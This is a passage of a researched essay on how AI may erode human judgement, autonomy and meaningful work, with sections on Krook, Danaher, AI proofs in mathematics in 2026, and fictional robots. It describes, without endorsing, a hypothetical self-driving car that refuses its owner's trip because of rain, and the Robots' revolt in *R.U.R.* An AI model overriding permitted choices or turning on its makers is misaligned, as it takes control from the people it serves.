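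Readers may prefer to fight for reasons that have nothing to do with judgement. B is certain to eliminate every human being, because the aliens replace people, while A leaves a chance of winning. In a fairer version, the invasion in A would certainly kill everyone, and the aliens in B would alter living people, who would keep their bodies, families and memories. Vallor also doesn't say whether the doubles feel anything. If they feel nothing, B leaves a planet with no conscious people. If they enjoy their dinners and love their children, B is harder to refuse, and anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good should accept it.

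Even in the fairer version, many people would probably regard B as a terrible loss. So when they hope that humanity survives, they want people not just to eat and work but to be able to question and change how they live. This does not make bare survival worthless, because survivors who are out of practice at thinking can start again. Nor does it show that a partial loss of judgement is worse than a risk of extinction.

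The doubles' loss is total, permanent and universal, so B could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Vallor calls talk of existential risk from AGI "a magician's distraction", but her position is closer to the risk scholars' than this suggests. They could agree with her about B and still ask whether anything people do now leads to it. Her evidence in 2023 included writing apps whose makers advertised a bot that would propose plot twists for the author to choose from. Vallor thinks an author who uses one has given up the most important part of storytelling. Perhaps so, but the author can still reject every suggestion, which none of the doubles could do.

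### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had made a related argument half a century earlier. In 1966, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he created ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that users believed the program was intelligent and that others hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

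The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that people can program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. For example, a program could decide which of two prisoners is more likely to reoffend. A judge who releases one of them makes a choice, because she also has to settle what he deserves and how much risk his neighbours should bear.

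Weizenbaum thought the limits on using computers were a matter of what people ought to do, not of how well the machines work. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes him as accepting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. But he thought they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he also allowed that a computer might one day develop a sense of itself, and was willing to think of it as a kind of animal.

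A prisoner could reasonably prefer a program to a judge if its sentences turned out to be fairer and more consistent, whatever the basis for its decisions. Weizenbaum's answer was that these tasks demand wisdom, and that nobody now has any way to make computers wise. That "now" is hard to reconcile with his claim that the bases of a computer's decisions would be "always and necessarily" unacceptable. If wisdom is what matters, a wise machine would be acceptable, so he needed a further reason to rule out all machines. The best candidate is responsibility, because a judge can be ashamed of a bad sentence and the prisoner's family can hold her to account.

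Weizenbaum's concern with autonomy is less about people's control over their own lives than about who should answer for decisions about others. The prisoner does not choose his sentence, whether a judge or software decides it. But if software took over, the judge would no longer exercise her own moral judgement, and Weizenbaum thought that the capacity to choose is what makes people human.

### Eisikovits on chance and writing

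In his July 2023 Scientific American essay, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits treats judgement as an ability that people maintain by making everyday decisions. He does not define autonomy, but his argument relies on a notion of competence. A manager who has let software rank job applicants for years may still have the right to overrule it but no longer be able to tell when she should.

Eisikovits also fears for two things that people seldom connect with autonomy, one of which is chance. People come across a place, a person or an activity by accident, are drawn in, and later feel grateful. Recommendation systems replace some of these accidents with prediction. Nobody chooses an accident, so losing one is not a loss of control. If anything, a system that accurately predicts what a listener will like gives her more of what she would have chosen. His complaint makes sense only if living one's own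 life includes having one's tastes changed by things one did not choose. Vallor's story about the guitar relies on the same assumption. Both could be wrong about the software's effect, since a teenager in a small town may hear more unfamiliar music through an app than on local radio.

Eisikovits thinks that ChatGPT is eliminating college writing assignments, and that educators will lose a key tool for teaching critical thinking. Teachers can still ask students to write in class or question them aloud, though Vallor notes that worries about accessibility and students' anxiety often rule out oral exams. Eisikovits and Vallor both value the essay because writing one makes a student find out whether her argument is coherent.

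### Krook on a benevolent guardian

The legal scholar Joshua Krook defends the most radical version of this argument in *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025). He assumes an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests, and argues that losing autonomy to it would still be an existential threat "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

He defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without external control. He adds the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. On this view, the smoker is freer when he acts on the wish he endorses, and an addict loses autonomy even though nobody else controls him. Vallor asks for something different, because her bored child has to create an ideal to live up to, while the smoker already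 has one.

Krook starts from the premise that people have free will and autonomy, and that nothing makes up for losing them. In his account, AI then becomes better than people at a wide range of tasks. People hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself is irrational because the result is worse. Finally, institutions come to prefer the machine's decisions and resist human ones. His early example is dating. The founder of Bumble, a dating app whose users had tired of swiping through profiles, proposed chatbots that would date each other to find out which users were compatible.

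Krook uses slavery to argue that happiness would not make up for lost autonomy. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. His answer shows that the slaveholders were wrong, but because the enslaved people were unhappy, it can't show that real happiness would not make up for lost autonomy. Slaveholders also used people for their own profit, whereas Krook's AGI has no self-interested goals.

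Krook's second comparison, to conservatorship, is closer. In a conservatorship, a court gives a guardian control over someone's affairs because it judges that they cannot manage them alone. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father gained control of her money, her working day and whether she could marry. She objected, eventually telling the judge that she just wanted her life back, but she could not leave. By contrast, most people in Krook's scenario give their decisions away gladly and could, at first, take them back.

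The last step of Krook's argument is therefore the important one. He describes the safety record of Waymo's self-driving cars, which had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in a study of insurance data. He then imagines a car that will not drive its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. She could drive herself, unless insurers or the law had made human driving impractical. If other institutions did the same for jobs, loans and medicine, people would be in Spears's position whether or not they had agreed to it. Krook supports this step mainly by analogy, so it remains possible, but he gives little reason to think it is likely.

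Krook's use of "existential" also needs a qualification. He calls the decline of autonomy irrevocable, which would make it fit Bostrom's definition. But Spears regained control of her life after thirteen years, and Krook says people may take a long time to find their own voice again, which implies that they could.

### How AI differs from a doctor or a map

None of these writers can object to all reliance on others. People ask doctors what to take, follow maps through unfamiliar cities and get much of what they believe from books. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. Writing may have had that effect, but few readers would give up books to get better memories. A patient who follows her doctor's advice still uses her judgement, because she has to decide whether to trust him, whether to ask someone else, and whether a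 longer life is worth the side effects.

Defenders of the argument can point out that a popular AI model may give millions of people the same slant, while a doctor with a bad habit of mind misleads only her own patients. This scale makes mistakes more harmful, but the reliance is not new in kind, since scriptures and school textbooks have also given millions of people the same slant.

Opacity is a more serious difference. Weizenbaum thought that large AI programs were incomprehensible. The University of St Andrews lecture slides *What computers shouldn’t do* illustrate his point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Someone may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move. Vallor adds that when a user asks a language model for its reasons, it produces a plausible account the same way it produced the answer, and the account may be fiction. Many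 newer models write out steps before they answer, but those steps may not be what led to the answer either. Doctors also make up reasons after the fact, and few patients could follow the biochemistry. Patients are protected because other doctors can check a diagnosis and a regulator can strike off a bad practitioner. Governments could set up similar checks for AI, so opacity is mainly a reason to do so.

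Private ownership matters because the company behind an assistant has shareholders and perhaps advertisers, whereas a doctor has a duty to her patient. Krook cites a complaint by Jack Conte, who runs the artists' funding site Patreon, that platforms now ignore whom users have chosen to follow and show them whatever is most likely to hold their attention. However, newspapers have long had owners with interests of their own, and a public library could offer an assistant that sold nothing. A library's assistant would remove the outside control that Krook fears, but it would not help with Vallor's worry, because people would exercise their judgement just as little.

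The best reason to distinguish AI from maps or doctors is that it can cover every domain at once. Someone who follows a map still decides where to go and whom to visit. A general assistant can suggest the destination and the friends, and advise her on whether she relies on it too much. If people maintain their judgement by using it in some parts of their lives, relying on a doctor is harmless because they can practise elsewhere, but relying on one system for everything would leave them nowhere to practise. This comes closest to a difference in kind, and it matters most for children. An adult who hands over her decisions has spent decades making her own and can often tell when advice is bad, but a child who has always asked the assistant may never learn to.

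That answer was weaker when most of these texts appeared. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 mainly answered in text, so users had to read the answer and then act on it themselves, which gave them another chance to think. Vallor expected in her lecture that assistants would soon carry out the follow-up actions they suggested. Agents that do so remove that chance, unless their makers require the user's approval and users think before giving it. Krook wrote in March 2025 about a future AGI, but his examples are mostly chatbots and recommendation feeds.

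### Whether people will correct themselves

The philosopher Daniel Story thinks that Vallor underestimates people. In *Review of The AI Mirror*, Story (2024) recalls that the public at first misunderstood what a photograph could prove. Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, believed that the Cottingley photographs showed real fairies. People have since learned the limits of photographic evidence, and Story expects them to learn the limits of language models in the same way, saying that our creations rarely fool us forever.

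Krook's own paper offers some support for this. It cites a survey he helped to conduct on people's willingness to take legal advice from a language model. Respondents said they would rely on one for questions about property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not for a divorce. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do.

Story's example involves a false belief, but judgement can also fade without one. A man may know that a chatbot has never lost anyone and still let it write his letter to a widow, because it is late and the letter is hard to write. If he does this every time, he will not learn what to say to someone who is grieving. Experiments would be needed to show whether such habits cause people to lose skills.

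Vallor herself gives a better reason for hope than photography. She borrows it from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who observed in 1984 that people often notice what a practice meant to them when a technology has almost replaced it. People returned to cooking after the microwave arrived, and they still run outdoors despite the treadmill. But such revivals mostly reach people with time and money to spare. Vallor worries about this with human attention, which she thinks is already a luxury in many settings, while everyone else gets AI as a substitute.

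The reviewer in Comment objects instead that Vallor has no settled view of what people are. She follows Ortega in saying that people make themselves, but she also approves of the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that people naturally depend on one another. The reviewer thinks these views lead to very different projects, and that Vallor needs a religious account of human beings to choose between them.

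Nobody learns to judge alone, and children learn it from people they depend on. A good piano teacher, for example, gradually teaches her pupils to choose pieces without her. Software can be assessed in the same way, by whether it leaves people more able to judge for themselves. A chatbot that asked a student what she thought before it answered might do more for her judgement than an overbearing human tutor, who might weaken it. Vallor accepts that developers could build such tools, but she expects few of them to, because they are selling relief from the effort of thinking.

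## The argument that machines will take away what makes effort meaningful

Vallor and Krook worry about people who give up their judgement. But people who keep their judgement might still find that their work makes no difference, because a machine has already done it better. John Danaher, a philosopher of technology at the University of Galway, raised this problem several years before ChatGPT. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (Danaher, 2017), he sets aside the question of how to share out the gains if machines do most jobs, and asks what people would do with their lives.

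### The severance problem

Danaher's worry is that machines could cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. He calls this the severance problem. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Much of the meaning in people's lives comes from helping to bring about something good, such as a patient's recovery, a discovery or a beautiful building.
2. Effort gives this kind of meaning only if it contributes something that would otherwise be missing.
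3. Machines will bring about more and more of these things without people's help, and will do it better.
4. People will therefore contribute less and less that would otherwise be missing, and their lives will lose this kind of meaning.

The argument depends on the claim that a contribution is meaningful only if it would otherwise be missing. Without that claim, people's own efforts could mean as much as before even if machines cured every disease.

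Taken strictly, the claim is false, because effort can be meaningful even when someone else would have achieved the same result. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin a paper setting out the theory of natural selection, on which Darwin had been working for about twenty years. Biologists would have had the theory without Darwin, yet nobody thinks he wasted those years. A lifeguard's rescue is also still meaningful if a colleague close behind her would have reached the swimmer. But in both cases somebody had to do the work, and Darwin and the lifeguard were among those who did it. If a machine pulled every struggling swimmer out within seconds, nobody would have to, and a lifeguard who swam out anyway would add nothing to the rescue. The argument requires only the weaker claim that effort aimed at a result loses its point when nobody has to make it.

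IAI's *Can AI Generate Meaning In Our Lives* explains why losing work to AI frightens even people who dislike their jobs. Although they ought to be glad to escape degrading and insecure work, they fear a world where nothing they could contribute would have a point. A life of hobbies and entertainment does not seem to make up for that.

People can lose this kind of meaning without losing their jobs. In *AI won’t steal your job, just make it meaningless*, Danaher calls the threat of mass unemployment greatly exaggerated. He expects people to keep working alongside machines that take over the satisfying parts of their jobs. Suppose a heating engineer who used to work out why a boiler had failed now fits whatever part an app specifies. Her customers still have heating and her pay is the same, but she has lost the part of the job she was proud of.

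### Nyholm on which tasks the machines take

Sven Nyholm, a professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, thinks AI's effect on meaning depends on which tasks people hand over, as Tubali reports in *The hidden cost of letting AI make your life easier*. In his view, AI threatens meaning if it takes the meaningful activities and leaves people the rest, and adds to meaning if it takes the meaningless ones.

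This requires some way to tell them apart. Nyholm rejects the view that an activity is meaningful whenever it feels so, since that would end the discussion. He draws several criteria from other philosophers:

- doing good, seeking truth and appreciating beauty;
- developing the better sides of human nature and handling the worse ones with care;
- belonging to something larger than oneself, through close relationships, a community or help given to others;
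- pursuing long projects in which a person makes progress, builds up skill and earns the recognition of her peers.

He adds that meaning comes in degrees and on different scales, so an afternoon, a friendship, or a whole life can have it.

Machines cannot cut all of these off in the way Danaher describes. Helping others often depends on a result that a machine might deliver sooner, but enjoying a string quartet or being somebody's friend does not. Danaher's argument therefore can't show that life would lose all its meaning. Nyholm's view is less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because companies choose what to automate by what they can build and sell rather than by which tasks are meaningless. For example, they had software that painted pictures before they had a robot that could clear up a kitchen.

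Nyholm sees a danger already at work, which he calls the achievement gap. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee placed the program's stones on the board. Nobody credited him with the win, and Nyholm expects more people to end up in jobs like his, carrying out tasks for which the intelligence comes from elsewhere. The employee was Aja Huang, a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's main programmers, contrary to Tubali's suggestion that he may not have fully understood the rules. The example still supports Nyholm's point, because Huang could be proud of helping to build the program but not of moving its stones.

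People can close an achievement gap by doing the work themselves. In 2023 the artist Boris Eldagsen turned down a prize in the Sony World Photography competition because he had made his picture with AI, and said that people who do this deserve no credit as photographers. He could have earned that credit by taking a photograph himself. The severance problem is harder to escape, because someone who does the work themselves gets the credit but may still produce only what others already have.

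### Loss of meaning when AI goes well

Bostrom takes up the same worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if AI turned out well. He imagines a "solved world" in which humanity has reached technological maturity and governs itself decently. Machines do all the jobs, so people turn to leisure, but many leisure activities also have practical purposes that technology could serve better. A man who runs to keep fit could take a more effective pill, and a woman who likes choosing furniture could leave it to software that predicts her taste more accurately than she can. Even parents might wonder whether a machine would bring up their children better than they do. Humanity would have avoided existential catastrophe as Bostrom earlier defined it, but he still asks whether people would have anything worth doing.

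His answer is fairly hopeful. People in such a world could enjoy great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals, as players of games do. They could also keep up traditions and relationships that require a particular person. For example, a man who has promised his dying mother that he will look after her garden can't keep that promise by having a robot weed it.

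Danaher's question is about meaning, so pleasure does not answer it. Goals that people invent are a better answer, though they may seem flimsy because people could drop them at any time and nobody would be worse off. Mountaineers already climb peaks that have a cable car to the top, and few of them think the cable car makes the climb pointless. Promises and relationships are a better answer still, because neglecting them leaves someone else worse off.

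Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to add the loss of meaning to the list of AI risks. He calls it "ikigai risk" and places it beside existential risk, in which everyone dies, and suffering risk, in which people wish they were dead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* later adopted his term. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar concern as its last problem, the "philosophical disruptions" for people living with AI. Listing the loss makes it harder for researchers to overlook, but also suggests a single condition that would affect everyone at once. If Nyholm is right, meaning would be lost in some activities and not others, at different times, and some people would hardly feel the loss.

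### Chess and Go

People have kept playing chess since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The game still has professionals, championships and large audiences, and millions of amateurs play online. Players at every level train with programs that would beat them.

This is some evidence against the severance argument, but only for activities like games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Checkmate has no use outside chess, so a machine that delivers it faster takes nothing from the players. Two friends playing chess also create a game that did not exist before, and no program can play it for them.

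Players' own accounts vary more than the crowds suggest. Kasparov stayed at the top of the world rankings until he retired in 2005, eight years after his defeat. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, and Tubali notes Lee's admission that Go had lost its meaning for him. A club player has always known hundreds of people who could beat her, and a program is one more such opponent, but someone who has devoted his life to playing the best Go in the world has lost his goal. The number of players doesn't measure losses like his, because it includes only people who still want to play. It also changes for unrelated reasons, such as a popular television series.

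### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is a harder test than chess because others can use a theorem once it is proved, and nobody else can then be the first to prove it. During 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

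On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and each took on average as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, whom Roberts quotes in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

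OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and the mathematicians who advised it on the release did not endorse them, according to International Business Times's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Only about 300 results came with a computer-checkable version, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a wrong sign and revised 14 more. Even a correct proof can be unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of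 his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it in the bin as a journal editor.

Even so, the release did to some people what Danaher predicted. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that it had wiped out the whole research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, had felt something similar a few weeks earlier. His group had been studying how people find proofs so that it could teach computers to find them. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, writes that language models can now prove interesting theorems without such insights, so one of the group's main motives has disappeared. He still thinks that how people find proofs is worth studying. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes Kirwin Hampshire, who reacted to earlier results with "a profound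 spiritual crisis". For him, learning mathematics is bound up with discovery and creation, and he asked whether authors would keep writing if a library already held every possible book.

Gowers did not sign the letter of 11 September, in which 25 other Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. If they are right, the severance argument does not apply, because a machine that supplies the answers has not done what mathematicians were trying to do. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared getting answers this way to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. Vallor makes the same point with the example of a robot on the mountain top.

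William Thurston, who won the medal in 1982, long ago asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. This counts against any suspicion that the medallists changed their goal only once machines began to outdo them. Gowers has a better objection, which is that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He had described this range of attitudes a quarter of a century earlier. The argument that machines will take away what makes effort meaningful applies to the problem-solvers, and it would be wrong to tell them that they had misunderstood their own subject.

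People who care most about understanding may still have plenty to do. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude, the company's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Several independent checks of the code had succeeded, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, so anyone who wants that answer still has to look for it. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel this as an end, and that for him it was the loss of "a principal guiding light", but he believed that something far greater was beginning across science.

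Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed, and that groups of people will work out what an AI's proof means just as they do with long human proofs. Machines may also get better at explaining, and if an AI could explain its proof clearly, mathematicians would be more like students than explorers. Learning a theorem would still have a point, because no machine can understand it on a student's behalf, but this is a smaller ambition than the one that brought most mathematicians into the field.

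For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. Many were optimistic about their own work in the near future. Even those who thought AI might eventually surpass people at everything in mathematics said this would not change why someone might want to do it. The interviews took place before the Navier-Stokes announcement and the October release, and some of them might answer differently now. Other mathematicians have since organised against AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

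The comparison with chess breaks down over money, because spectators pay to watch people play chess, but hardly anyone would pay to watch a person prove what a machine proved last year. Universities may still employ mathematicians to teach and to decide which results matter. Terence Tao expects people to keep deciding which results matter, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If universities employ far fewer mathematicians, mathematics could survive as a pastime but lose the long projects and expert peers that Nyholm counts among the sources of meaning.

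### Which activities the argument reaches

The severance argument applies to work that people do for a result that anyone or anything could supply. Much paid work is like this, and so is trying to be first with a discovery. The argument does not apply to games, learning, or playing the piano for pleasure, because people do these for their own sake. It also does not apply when it matters who does something. For example, a grandmother who gets a letter from her grandson would not prefer a better letter from a machine.

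Most occupations mix these, and people in the same occupation can differ, as Gowers and the medallists do. A machine might improve on some of a nurse's results, such as giving the right dose at the right time, but a frightened patient may also want a human being in the room. Philosophy seems safer than mathematics because philosophers have no agreed list of important open questions, as Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out. No company can announce that it has worked through such a list. But a philosopher who wanted above all to settle a question herself could still lose the chance.

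The argument often gives the least reason to restrict machines in the cases where it applies most clearly. If a program finishes a cancer researcher's life's work in a week, she has lost something real. But she could not ask patients to wait ten years for her to finish it herself, and she would not want to if she went into the work for their sake. Nobody's health depends on how soon someone proves the Riemann hypothesis, so leaving such problems to people would do much less harm. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI made a similar recommendation, that companies should not test their internal models on advanced problems.

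## What literary scholars find in stories of dangerous machines

Fiction writers imagined most of these losses long before computers existed. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidens who think, speak and wait on him. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* calls this the oldest known story of something like AI. In medieval legends, the scholar Roger Bacon owns a bronze head that can answer any question, and in some versions a terrified layperson destroys it.

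Some literary scholars use stories of dangerous machines to identify dangers that engineers have overlooked. Others think the stories are themselves dangerous because engineers and journalists mistake them for forecasts.

### Four hopes and the fears they contain

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published a study of about 300 works about intelligent machines, some fictional and some not. They found four hopes, each with a matching fear, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, restated the list for a survey:

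- Immortality turns into inhumanity. AI keeps people alive for longer and longer, but someone who replaces enough of herself to manage this may end up more machine than human.
- Ease turns into obsolescence. Machines free people from work, and then nobody needs people for anything.
- Gratification turns into alienation. An artificial friend meets every desire so well that people stop looking for one another's company.
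- Dominance turns into uprising. Intelligent weapons protect this comfortable life until they turn on their owners.

In a lecture, Dihal argued that the hopes go wrong because people want machines to do things that require humanlike qualities, which would also let the machines refuse. This explains the fear of uprising well, since a weapon that can outwit any enemy general might also outwit the general it serves. It does not explain the other three fears, in which the machine does exactly what people asked. The perfect artificial friend never disobeys, but it makes real friends seem like hard work. Better control over machines could therefore prevent an uprising but not alienation.

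Films may have drawn more attention to disobedient machines than to obedient ones that do harm. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control and loss of control were recurring themes in films about AI.

Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, objects that Cave and Dihal's categories leave out the history and culture behind each work, and that they mix fiction with non-fiction as if both served the same purpose. The categories are still useful for counting, but someone has to read the work to see what a particular writer does with a fear.

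### Made workers in *R.U.R.*

The basic plot of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* is the model for later stories of robot revolt. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In it, a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers out of living tissue and sells them all over the world, and governments use some of them as soldiers. Eventually the Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

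Close reading, which attends to a text's wording and order as well as its events, shows that people are under threat well before the Robots revolt. In the opening scene the general manager, Domin, explains to a visitor, Helena Glory, how the engineer young Rossum designed the Robot. Domin says that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy, just as a petrol engine must not have tassels. The best worker, in his account, is the cheapest, so young Rossum took a human being and removed whatever did not help with work. By that standard, a human worker who hums at his bench is badly designed. Čapek makes comedy of the confusion between people and Robots when Helena refuses to believe that Domin's secretary is a Robot and then takes the company's directors for Robots.

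When the play resumes ten years later, women have stopped having children, which Alquist blames on a life in which nobody has to work or suffer. The Robots kill people who were already dying out. In Cave and Dihal's terms, ease had made humans obsolete before their dominance over the Robots led to an uprising. Even if the Robots had stayed perfectly obedient, humanity would still have died out, only later.

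A plot summary also leaves out the humans' share of the blame. The company's commercial director says that its managers never really controlled production, because the whole world wanted Robots. When Alquist asks the Robots why they killed everyone, they answer that anyone who wants to be like people has to kill and rule, and tell him to read history. Heffernan reads the play as an attack on the belief that faster production is always progress. She compares Domin's promise of a world without poverty or work with what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says about abundance.

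Interpretations and translations of the ending of *R.U.R.* differ. A synopsis printed with the English version says that the audience sees mankind about to start afresh, and that "Nature has won out, after all". But the new Adam and Eve are both Robots, so mankind starts afresh only if they count as part of it. Bostrom could accept them, since he does not require humanity's heirs to be human. Seton Hill University's *RUR*, an online guide to the play, reports that the first English translator, Paul Selver, merged two of the Robots into one and toned the ending down considerably. No English version included the Robot Damon's chilling final speech until the 1990s.

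### Dependence in "The Machine Stops"

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms. At the press of a button, the Machine brings them food, music and medicine and shows them one another's faces. They come to worship it, and they die when it breaks down, not in a revolt, though some exiles survive on the surface.

That summary leaves out how people judge what the Machine gives them. Near the beginning, Vashti talks to her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, and thinks he looks sad. She can't be sure, because the Machine transmits only a general idea of people, without fine shades of expression. She finds this "good enough". The narrator says that the Machine "rightly ignored" the rest, as makers of artificial fruit ignore the bloom on a grape. The word "rightly" expresses Vashti's view, not Forster's, and readers have to notice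 that the narrator has borrowed her way of thinking. Because her society had already lowered its standards, it found nothing to complain about.

The same thing happens when the Machine starts to fail. The music develops gasps, the bathwater smells, and the apparatus that writes poetry gets its rhymes wrong. People complain about each fault, then get used to it. Nobody can repair the Machine, because the repair equipment is also faulty and each person understands only one small task. People have served the Machine for years "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and by the time it stops, they have long since lost the skills to live without it. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave makes a milder version of this point, saying that people who use Google Maps can always find their way but have forgotten how to tell direction from the moss on trees.

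Forster also anticipated Vallor's worry about societies that only repeat the past. A fashionable lecturer in the story warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends tenth-hand ones.

The story does contain violence. When Kuno climbs to the surface without permission, the worm-like arms of the repair system drag him back and kill a woman who has come to help him. The arms seem to be clearing up a fault, and nothing suggests that they act out of hatred, so a reader who looks only for a villain will not find one.

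### Machines too stupid to rebel

Forster's Machine needs little intelligence to dominate people. *Artificial Stupidity* (Falk, 2020) draws attention to older works in which machines too stupid to outwit people still replace, oppress or seduce them. Michael Falk, who taught eighteenth-century literature at the University of Kent, thinks the public suffers from "Frankenstein Syndrome", the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape. He accepts that superintelligence may be possible, but complains that people who watch for it overlook the machines without judgement already all around them.

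Falk takes his idea of stupidity from Immanuel Kant, who treats it as a lack of judgement, the ability to apply concepts in the right place. Someone who lacks the concepts to make sense of a situation can learn them, but learning more concepts gives a person without judgement more ways to go wrong. His example is GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition program that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories with great accuracy. It had no means of telling whether a picture belonged in any of them, so it gave absurd answers with high confidence when someone rotated an object or pasted two images together.

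Falk's first literary example is Talus, an iron man in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene* (1590–96). Talus punishes lawbreakers for Artegall, the knight of justice. He can't be bribed, but he can't show mercy either, so Artegall has to supervise him. Supervision is tiring, and people like to leave unpleasant work to others. Artegall pities a prisoner, Munera, yet lets Talus chop off her hands and feet. He sends Talus to deal with peasants because he finds them disgusting. By the end, Talus is roaming a whole country unsupervised, and an obedient robot has replaced its master's conscience. Spenser might not have put it this way, since he defended the brutal English rule in Ireland that Falk notes this part of the poem draws on.

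In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes a professor whose wooden frame shuffles all the words of a language so that people can write books without genius or study. Forty pupils turn the handles and copy down any phrases that make sense. The professor wants 500 frames, which would need 20,000 people. Falk compares the pupils with the contractors who check transcripts for today's voice assistants. The machine cannot act, and the harm comes from the vain professor, who values it above his students.

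Olimpia, the automaton in Hoffmann's *The Sandman* whom Safranski also discusses, is dangerous because she listens so well. She never yawns, knits or looks out of the window while Nathanael talks. When his fiancée, Clara, criticises his poems, he calls her a lifeless automaton. Falk argues that Olimpia's stupidity makes her seductive, because she can do nothing to disturb Nathanael's fantasies.

The literary scholar Nina Beguš traces the related story of Pygmalion in the design of chatbots. In Ovid's version, a sculptor who dislikes real women carves an ideal one and falls in love with her. In Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, a professor of phonetics teaches a flower seller, Eliza Doolittle, to speak like a duchess. Weizenbaum named his chatbot ELIZA after her. The two versions suggest different designs for chatbots, because Ovid's statue exists to suit her maker, while Shaw's Eliza tells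 the professor that he has treated her badly and walks out. A companion app that could never say anything unwelcome to its user would be closer to the statue, and to Olimpia.

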